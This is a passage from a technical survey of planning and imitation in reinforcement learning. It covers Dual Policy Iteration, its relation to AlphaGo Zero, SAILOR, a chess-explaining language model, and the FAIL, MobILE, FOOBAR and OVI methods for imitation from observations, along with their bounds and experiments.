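For continuous control, Sun and colleagues fit a separate model for each time step, in which the next state is a linear function of the current state and action plus random noise. They approximate the cost by a quadratic function. For this combination, a classic method called the linear-quadratic regulator computes the best plan exactly, working backwards from the last step. To keep the planner near πₙ, they replace the cost with

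c′(s, a) = c(s, a)/μ − log πₙ(a | s),

which makes actions that πₙ rarely takes expensive. The program adjusts μ until the planner's distance from πₙ is within 10% of α. Here the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of how much two distributions differ. The planner also yields a formula for the disadvantage of every action, so the learner needs no extra trials to estimate it. The network then takes a natural gradient step, as in AggreVaTeD.

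Guided policy search, which Sergey Levine and others developed from 2013, already alternated between planning with local models and training a neural network. Its network copies the planner's actions, whereas DPI's network minimises the disadvantage relative to the planner in states from its own runs. This difference matters most at α = 0, when the planner adds nothing. Guided policy search then has the network copy itself, so learning stops, while DPI continues as conservative policy iteration and can still reach a local optimum.

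### Experiments

The cleanest comparison used ten randomly generated problems, each with 1,000 states and 5 actions. DPI and conservative policy iteration both learned a model from their trials and trained the same kind of linear classifier. The only difference was that DPI measured disadvantage relative to the planner rather than the current policy. DPI needed fewer trials to reach a given level of performance, but each iteration took longer because of the planning.

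Sun and colleagues then compared DPI with a version of TRPO that also learns a value function. The six tasks were Cart-pole, Swimmer, Hopper, Half-Cheetah and two helicopter manoeuvres. Over 20 random trials, DPI again needed fewer samples, but its iterations were slower. This comparison is weaker evidence of the value of planning, because TRPO has no model of the dynamics. DPI's planner also had access to the cost function, and the costs were quadratic, the form that a linear-quadratic planner handles best. Sun and colleagues report that this planner needs fairly smooth dynamics and costs, and works only over relatively short horizons.

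A third experiment tested whether one policy could work under varied physics. For Cart-pole and one helicopter task, they created ten environments by changing quantities such as the helicopter's mass or the pole's length. They trained on seven and tested on the other three. DPI planned separately in each training environment and updated a single network using all seven planners. It needed fewer samples than TRPO. A policy trained in only one environment stopped improving on the test environments.

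### Does the theory explain AlphaGo Zero?

None of these experiments uses tree search. Unlike DPI, AlphaGo Zero trains its network to imitate the search's visit counts and doesn't use disadvantages. An appendix to *Dual Policy Iteration* covers the related case where the learner copies only the planner's preferred action. The |Aₙ| term then disappears from the bound, and the theory guarantees at best a learner as good as the planner. Visit counts carry more information than a single preferred action, so neither the main analysis nor the one in the appendix fits them exactly.

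The theorem takes Δ(α), the gain from search, as given. Sun and colleagues argue that searching several steps ahead and then assuming play by πₙ must improve on πₙ. That holds if the search uses the true values of πₙ. AlphaGo Zero relies on its network's estimates instead, and according to *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023), search improves the policy provided those estimates are accurate enough. THOR has the same problem with a faulty oracle. AlphaGo Zero guarded against this problem by adopting a new player only after it had beaten the current one, a test that Anthony and colleagues found unnecessary in Hex. DPI's theory also assumes a fixed environment, but in self-play the opponent changes as the learner improves.

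AlphaGo Zero has no explicit trust region either. However, *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* (2020) proves that the visit counts in AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero, approximate the solution of a regularised policy optimisation problem, and TRPO belongs to the same family of methods.

In his thesis, Sun says that DPI "provides the first theoretical foundation" for Expert Iteration and AlphaGo Zero. By then there was another analysis that dealt with tree search directly. Jiang, Ekwedike and Liu (2018), in *Feedback-Based Tree Search for Reinforcement Learning*, published in May 2018, proved what they describe as the first sample complexity bounds for reinforcement learning with tree search. They consider K rounds of search to depth d, with a network that learns from each round. With high probability, the final policy's expected shortfall from the optimum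 is at most the sum of

- γ^(Kd) times the largest initial shortfall in any state;
- an error that depends on how well the networks can represent the policies and values;
- a sampling error that shrinks with more data and more search.

Deeper search reduces the number of rounds needed, but the computation per search grows exponentially with d. If γ is 0.99, seven rounds at depth seven still leave 61% of the initial shortfall in the first term. Jiang and colleagues used those settings to train an agent for one-on-one matches in the video game King of Glory. The agent beat four others trained by different methods, but it did only slightly better than a variant closer to AlphaGo Zero when both played a common set of opponents.

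This analysis comes closer to AlphaGo Zero than DPI's does, since it accounts for the search and the amount of data. But Jiang and colleagues give the result only for two actions per state, train the policy on estimated values instead of visit counts, and leave self-play to future work. Even with these gaps, their analysis makes the "first" in Sun's claim hard to defend for tree search. DPI's distinct contribution is to cover planners of any kind, including those that must learn the dynamics.

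### Robots and language models

Jain, Mohta and colleagues (2025), in *A Smooth Sea Never Made a Skilled SAILOR*, apply the idea to camera-guided robot arms and cite DPI as a precedent. Their method, SAILOR, starts with a policy that imitates human demonstrations. It also learns a model of the dynamics and a reward that measures how closely a situation resembles the demonstrations. A planner searches for small corrections to the policy's next few actions. After every ten rounds of practice, SAILOR relabels 64 recent runs with the planner's actions and trains the policy to copy those actions.

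SAILOR beat policies trained only on the same demonstrations in all 12 simulated tasks. For some tasks, Jain and colleagues collected 5 to 10 times as many demonstrations, and the imitation-only policies trained on them still did worse than SAILOR. But SAILOR also had 100,000 to 500,000 steps of practice, which those policies lacked. SAILOR performed worse without the step that trains the policy on the planner's actions, and also when its model was trained without the expert's data. The second result fits DPI's model-error theorem, since a planner that steers towards the expert's behaviour needs a model that is accurate for that behaviour.

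*Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) uses a similar loop to train QUEEN, a language model. QUEEN explains a position and suggests three moves, then analyses the position after each one. A second language model merges these analyses into a better explanation of the original position, and QUEEN trains on the result. Its estimated Elo rating rose from 1782 to 2697 over seven rounds, close to the median grandmaster's 2730 on the same scale. The rating fell from 2539 to 2434 in the fifth round, although each estimate is based on only 32 games.

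QUEEN creates its expert with outside help. It reads the board through a frozen chess network that already plays at a near-superhuman level. The chess engine Stockfish supplies a good move when all three suggestions are mistakes, and it filters out merged explanations that recommend a worse move than the original. DPI has no such outside check, so the rise in QUEEN's rating doesn't show how much planning and imitation would achieve alone.

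## Can a learner imitate an expert whose actions it cannot see?

DPI uses planning instead of an outside expert. Sometimes an expert exists, but the learner can only watch. A video of a person hammering a nail shows what happened but not the forces the person's muscles applied, and a robot with different joints couldn't copy those forces anyway. Sun, Vemula and colleagues (2019) proposed Forward Adversarial Imitation Learning (FAIL) for this problem in *Provably Efficient Imitation Learning from Observation Alone*. The learner has recordings of what the expert observed at each step, without actions or costs. It can practise the task from the start as often as it likes, but it doesn't see the cost of its own attempts either.

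The learner can therefore only try to reproduce the expert's observations, or at least the aspects that affect the cost. This works if the cost depends only on the observations. Kidambi, Chang and Sun (2021) point out in *MobILE* that if two sequences of actions produce the same observations, the learner can't tell from the recordings which sequence the expert prefers.

### Inferring the missing actions

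One approach is to guess the actions. The learner practises with actions of its own and trains an inverse model, which predicts an action from the observations before and after it. It then uses the model to label the expert's recordings and imitates the labels by supervised learning. Sun and colleagues object that the inverse model has no single right answer. If x and x′ are successive observations and a is the action between them, Bayes' rule gives

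P(a | x, x′) ∝ P(x′ | x, a) · P(a | x).

The first factor on the right describes how the world responds to actions. The second is the policy that chose the action, which differs between the learner's practice and the expert's recordings.

Suppose a robot on a slippery floor reaches the next tile 80% of the time if it drives slowly and 40% of the time if it drives fast. If the robot practises both equally often, two thirds of its successful moves are slow ones. An inverse model trained on this practice gives a two-thirds probability that a successful move by the expert was slow, even if the expert always drives fast. To correct the model, the learner would need the expert's actions, which it cannot see.

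The problem disappears if no two actions can lead from one observation to the same next observation, because each transition then identifies the action that produced it. If two actions always have the same result, the model can't tell them apart, but this does little harm when costs depend only on observations. The serious errors arise when outcomes are partly random.

### How FAIL works

FAIL doesn't try to recover the expert's actions. It looks for actions that have the same results. It learns a separate policy for each time step, starting with the first. At step h, with K possible actions, it does the following:

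1. The learner runs the policies it has already learned for the earlier steps, which stay fixed.
2. It takes a random action and records the next observation. It then starts again from the beginning, until it has enough records.
3. To evaluate a candidate policy π, it gives each record the weight K·π(a | x), where x is the observation at step h and a is the random action.
4. It chooses the policy whose next observations are hardest to tell apart from the expert's at the same point, then moves on to step h + 1.

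The weights let the learner evaluate every candidate policy on the same records. If there are five actions and a candidate always picks the second one, each record of that action counts five times and the rest are ignored. The weighted average is correct in expectation, but it becomes noisier as the number of actions grows.

Step 4 needs a measure of how different two sets of observations are. FAIL uses an integral probability metric. A discriminator f assigns a number to each observation, and F is the set of available discriminators. The metric is the largest difference between the two averages that any of them finds:

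d(P, Q) = max over f in F of ( E_P[f(x)] − E_Q[f(x)] ),

where P and Q are the distributions of the learner's and the expert's observations. If one discriminator measures the distance to a shelf, and the average is 3 metres for the learner and 1 metre for the expert, then d is at least 2.

The learner finds its policy by playing a game against the discriminators. In each round, the learner picks the discriminator that finds the largest difference, then updates the policy against all the discriminators picked so far. At the end, it keeps the policy with the smallest remaining difference.

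The performance difference lemma, on which DPI also relies, explains why this can control the cost. Let V\*(x) be the expert's cost-to-go from observation x. The learner's total cost exceeds the expert's by the sum, over all steps, of how much higher V\* is on average after the learner's action than after the expert's. AggreVaTeD needs an oracle for the expert's cost-to-go, whereas FAIL only needs its discriminator class F to contain V\* and doesn't have to identify it. If no function in F differs much on average between the learner's action and the expert's, then V\* doesn't either. The learner can therefore replace one H-step problem with a series of one-step games.

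### Too many discriminators, or too few

Sun and colleagues prove that the learner cannot generalise if F includes every bounded function, although that would be the simplest way to make sure F contains V\*. In their example, the right action produces a random observation from one half of a huge set, and the wrong action produces one from the other half. Suppose each half contains a million images, and the learner has ten images from the expert and ten from its own actions. Even if it takes the right action, the chance that any of its images also appears among the expert's is about 0.01%. A discriminator that has memorised the samples can therefore separate the two sets perfectly, whichever action the learner took. If one half of the images is brighter, a discriminator that measures only brightness would do much better.

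A limited set of discriminators causes a different problem. The lemma compares the learner's action with the expert's from states the learner visits, but the recordings only show the results of the expert's actions from states the expert visited. FAIL therefore relies on the learner already visiting the same states as the expert. Suppose the discriminators check a car's position at steps 5 and 6 but never its speed. A learner can reach the right positions at step 5 with the wrong speeds, and it will then be in the wrong positions at step 6 whatever it does.

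The inherent Bellman error measures this weakness. For a discriminator g at step h + 1, let Γg(x) be the average value of g at the next step if the expert acts from x. The error is

max over h and g in F at step h + 1, min over f in F at step h, of ‖f − Γg‖,

where ‖·‖ is the largest difference at any observation. It is zero if the discriminators at each step can measure everything that will affect the discriminators at the next step. In the car example, Γg depends on speed, which no discriminator at step 5 can measure.

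A larger F does not always reduce this error, though Sun and colleagues suggest that it intuitively does. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that adding a single function to a set with zero Bellman error can make the error positive. In FAIL's setting, where the only cost comes at the end, a set containing only V\* and −V\* has zero Bellman error because Γ turns the next step's V\* into the current one. The learner needs a larger set only because it doesn't know V\*, and each function it adds may require others to keep the error from rising.

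### The guarantee and its size

The main theorem assumes realizability, meaning that the available policies include the expert's and the discriminators include V\*. Total cost is at most 1. Let ε be the accuracy target for each one-step game and ε_B the inherent Bellman error, here averaged over the observations that the learner and the expert encounter. With probability 1 − δ, and with constants left out,

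J(π) − J(π\*) ≤ H²(ε + ε_B),

where J is expected total cost and π\* is the expert. The learner needs of the order of (HK/ε²) · log(|Π||F|/δ) trajectories, where |Π| and |F| are the numbers of candidate policies and discriminators per step. The number of possible observations doesn't appear, so the bound can apply to camera images. The factor H² arises because each game adds a small mismatch to the next step's starting point, and the learner pays for the accumulated mismatch at every step.

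The bound is large even for modest tasks. With H = 50, K = 5, no Bellman error and a total gap of 0.1, ε must be 0.1/2,500 = 0.00004. The bound is then about 1.6 × 10¹¹ trajectories, before the logarithm and constants. The theorem also requires on the order of K/ε² expert demonstrations, or about 3 billion. For a fixed gap, the number of trajectories grows with the fifth power of the horizon. The theorem therefore shows that the data requirement is polynomial, but it doesn't give a usable estimate of how much data a robot would need.

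Sun and colleagues identify three settings in which the Bellman error vanishes:

- **Smooth tasks.** If costs, dynamics and the expert's policy change gradually with the observation, F can consist of all bounded functions that change gradually enough. The number of trajectories then grows exponentially with the dimension of the observation space. In the example above, each extra dimension multiplies the bound by KL/ε, where L measures how fast things can change. For L = 1 this is 125,000.
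- **An expert on call.** The expert takes over for one step from a state the learner has reached, and the learner sees only the resulting observation. Both actions now start from the same states, so the bound on the gap falls from H²ε to Hε. The example needs about 6 × 10⁷ trajectories instead of 1.6 × 10¹¹.
- **Known groups of equivalent observations.** All observations in a group have the same cost, the same expert behaviour and the same chances of leading to each other group. The discriminators then only need one value per group.

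### What observations add to trial and error

Recordings of an expert can exponentially reduce the number of trajectories a reinforcement learner needs, even if they leave out the expert's actions. Sun and colleagues prove this using a binary tree like the one in the AggreVaTeD paper, with noisy costs only at the leaves. If the tree has H levels, any reinforcement learning algorithm needs on the order of 2ᴴ/ε² trajectories in the worst case to find a policy within ε of the best.

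Now suppose the learner has one sequence of observations from an optimal expert. At each node, starting from the root, it tries both directions and keeps the one that leads to the expert's next observation. It therefore finds the whole path in at most 2(H − 1) trajectories, or 38 for a tree with 20 levels. If the best leaf in that tree is better than the others by 0.1, a reinforcement learner needs at least about 728,000 trajectories to find it with a probability above two thirds, according to the lower bound behind the theorem.

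The algorithm in this proof is a simple search, not FAIL. An inverse model, which guesses the expert's actions, would also work here because left and right always lead to different nodes. The example therefore shows how valuable observations can be, but gives no reason to prefer FAIL over an inverse model.

### Experiments

Sun and colleagues tested FAIL on three simulated tasks. Swimmer lasts 100 steps. Reacher and FetchReach last 50 steps each, and in both a robot arm has to reach a target. Swimmer gives a reward at every step, while FetchReach gives one only for reaching the target. The researchers tested Reacher with each kind of reward. They divided each dimension of the action into five values, so an arm with two joints has 25 combined actions.

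Sun and colleagues compared their method with generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon introduced in 2016. GAIL trains a discriminator to tell the learner's states and actions from the expert's, and uses reinforcement learning to make the learner harder to distinguish from the expert. Sun and colleagues removed the actions from the discriminator's input. They gave both methods 6, 12 or 25 demonstrations, with one million training samples on the dense-reward tasks, and averaged the results over ten trials.

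FAIL did much better than GAIL on both sparse-reward tasks and better in every configuration of dense-reward Reacher, but GAIL did better in some configurations of Swimmer (labeled Hopper in one figure caption). Sun and colleagues attribute the sparse-reward results to FAIL matching the expert's observations at each step, including the last, when the arm should be at the target. The modified GAIL matches only the average over the whole run, which is the same for an arm that moves to the target and one that starts there and moves away.

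This explanation is plausible, but the two methods also differ in their discriminators, their policies and how they optimise them. GAIfO would have been a stronger comparison. It is a variant of GAIL whose discriminator takes pairs of successive states as input and so retains some information about the order of states. In *DEALIO*, Torabi, Warnell and Stone (2021) describe GAIfO as performing well but needing a great many samples.

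Sun and colleagues attribute the weaker results on Swimmer to its longer horizon. FAIL has to learn a new policy for every step, while GAIL trains one policy on all the data. Swimmer was the only task with a longer horizon, so the experiments can't separate the effect of the horizon from that of Swimmer's other features. They also tried a variant that keeps the earlier parts of each run, which FAIL discards, and continues to update the earlier policies. This variant could learn from fewer samples, especially with a budget of 250,000.

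### Finding out which action to take

MobILE, which Kidambi and colleagues developed two years later, uses one policy for all steps and reuses all its data. It learns a model of the dynamics and trains its policy inside the model to match the expert's observations. Where the model is uncertain, a bonus offsets the penalty for differing from the expert, so the learner goes there and improves the model. For a task with S states and A actions, the gap to the expert after T practice runs and N expert observations is of the order of

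H³S√(A/T) + H√(ln|F| / N).

There is no Bellman error, but the learner's model class must contain the true dynamics, and this version of the bound depends on the number of states.

Kidambi and colleagues also prove that missing actions unavoidably make learning harder. A learner facing A slot machines, with unlimited recordings of an expert's winnings, knows how much the best machine pays but not which machine it is, so it has to try them. In the worst case, its regret over T attempts is at least of the order of √(AT). It therefore needs about A/ε² attempts to bring its average regret down to ε, the same dependence on A and ε as in FAIL's bound. Methods that see the expert's actions need an amount of data that grows only with a power of ln A.

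They conclude that the learner should explore strategically, because the regret of simple random exploration grows as T^(2/3) instead of √T. The difference matters if mistakes during training do harm. If only the final policy counts, trying all machines equally often finds a good one in about as many attempts as strategic exploration, up to a logarithmic factor. So FAIL's random actions are less wasteful than they seem.

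In experiments on five simulated tasks, MobILE consistently did better than GAIfO and two methods that infer the expert's actions. It matched or exceeded supervised imitation and GAIL, which were both given the expert's actions. With ten demonstrations it reached 111% of the expert's score on Hopper and 97.5% on Walker, counting the best policy from each of five runs. Without the exploration bonus it learned more slowly or failed to match the expert. Kidambi and colleagues didn't include FAIL in the comparison.

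### FAIL as a way back to useful states

Bagnell later used FAIL as part of a method that can outperform its demonstrations. In *Hybrid Reinforcement Learning from Offline Observation Alone*, Song, Bagnell and Singh (2024) consider a learner that has recorded observations of mixed quality and also receives rewards when it practises. An older algorithm, Policy Search by Dynamic Programming, can solve this problem by training the last step first and working backwards, but it needs to start practice runs from recorded states, which is usually possible only in a simulator.

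Their method, FOOBAR, first uses FAIL to learn policies that reach a mix of states similar to the recorded one, and then trains backwards from those states. The first phase only has to reach the useful states often enough, since the second can improve on the recorded behaviour. The theory requires that some available policy produces a mix of states that the discriminators cannot distinguish from the recorded one.

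One test was a "combination lock" with 100 steps and ten actions per step. A single wrong action ruins the attempt, so random exploration would need about 10¹⁰⁰ attempts to earn a reward. FOOBAR solved the lock with far fewer samples than a leading method that used no recordings, but somewhat more than a method whose recordings included actions and rewards. On a simulated hammering task, the FAIL phase needed ten times as many samples as the backward phase and still didn't reproduce the recorded states perfectly.

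Song and colleagues also tested FOOBAR on a ten-step lock with data that no policy could have produced. In a mild case, the FAIL policies succeeded only 12% as often as the optimal policy, but this was enough for the backward phase to reach the optimum. In a case designed to be hard, FOOBAR never succeeded, while the older algorithm solved the task using resets.

### Is realizability enough?

Sun and colleagues left open whether a learner without a model can still match the expert from recorded observations, using a polynomial number of samples, when the Bellman error may be large. The question assumes that the policies include the expert's and the discriminators include V\*.

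They show that a learner with a suitable class of models can imitate an expert without seeing its actions. The learner applies every candidate model and policy to every discriminator and adds the results to the set of discriminators, F, which removes the Bellman error. This needs only a polynomial number of samples, but a direct implementation takes on the order of |F|ᴴ computing steps, where H is the number of time steps in the task. With 10 discriminators and 50 time steps, that is 10⁵⁰. The learner also considers only policies that always take the action with the lowest estimated cost-to-go, and these are guaranteed to include an optimal expert's policy but not a mediocre one's.

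FOOBAR doesn't settle the question for learners without a model, because its analysis assumes zero Bellman error. The closest recent result is about experts whose actions are visible. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm called OVI, which also learns one step at a time by playing a game against candidate value functions. The expert supplies actions for the states the learner reaches. OVI then needs only a class of functions that contains the expert's action values. It doesn't need zero Bellman error or a policy class that contains the expert's policy.

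| Method | What the expert provides | What the learner's classes must contain |
|---|---|---|
| FAIL | Recorded observations | The expert's policy and V\*, with a small Bellman error |
| FAIL with an expert on call | The next observation from the learner's own states | The expert's policy and V\* |
| FAIL with a model | Recorded observations | The true dynamics and V\* |
| MobILE | Recorded observations | The true dynamics and the cost function |
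| OVI | Actions in the learner's own states | The expert's action values |

Viano and colleagues prove that their result requires the expert's labels. If the learner has only recordings, even ones that include actions, the number of demonstrations it needs can grow with the number of states, even in two-step tasks with just two candidate value functions. But the learner in this proof cannot practise, whereas FAIL's can, so the proof doesn't rule out a positive answer to the 2019 question. They also show that knowing the exact reward function isn't enough, even with both practice and labels, because rewards indicate which states are good but not which actions lead there. MobILE can use the cost function instead of V\* because it also learns the dynamics. The question still appears to be open for a learner that has neither a model nor an expert it can query.
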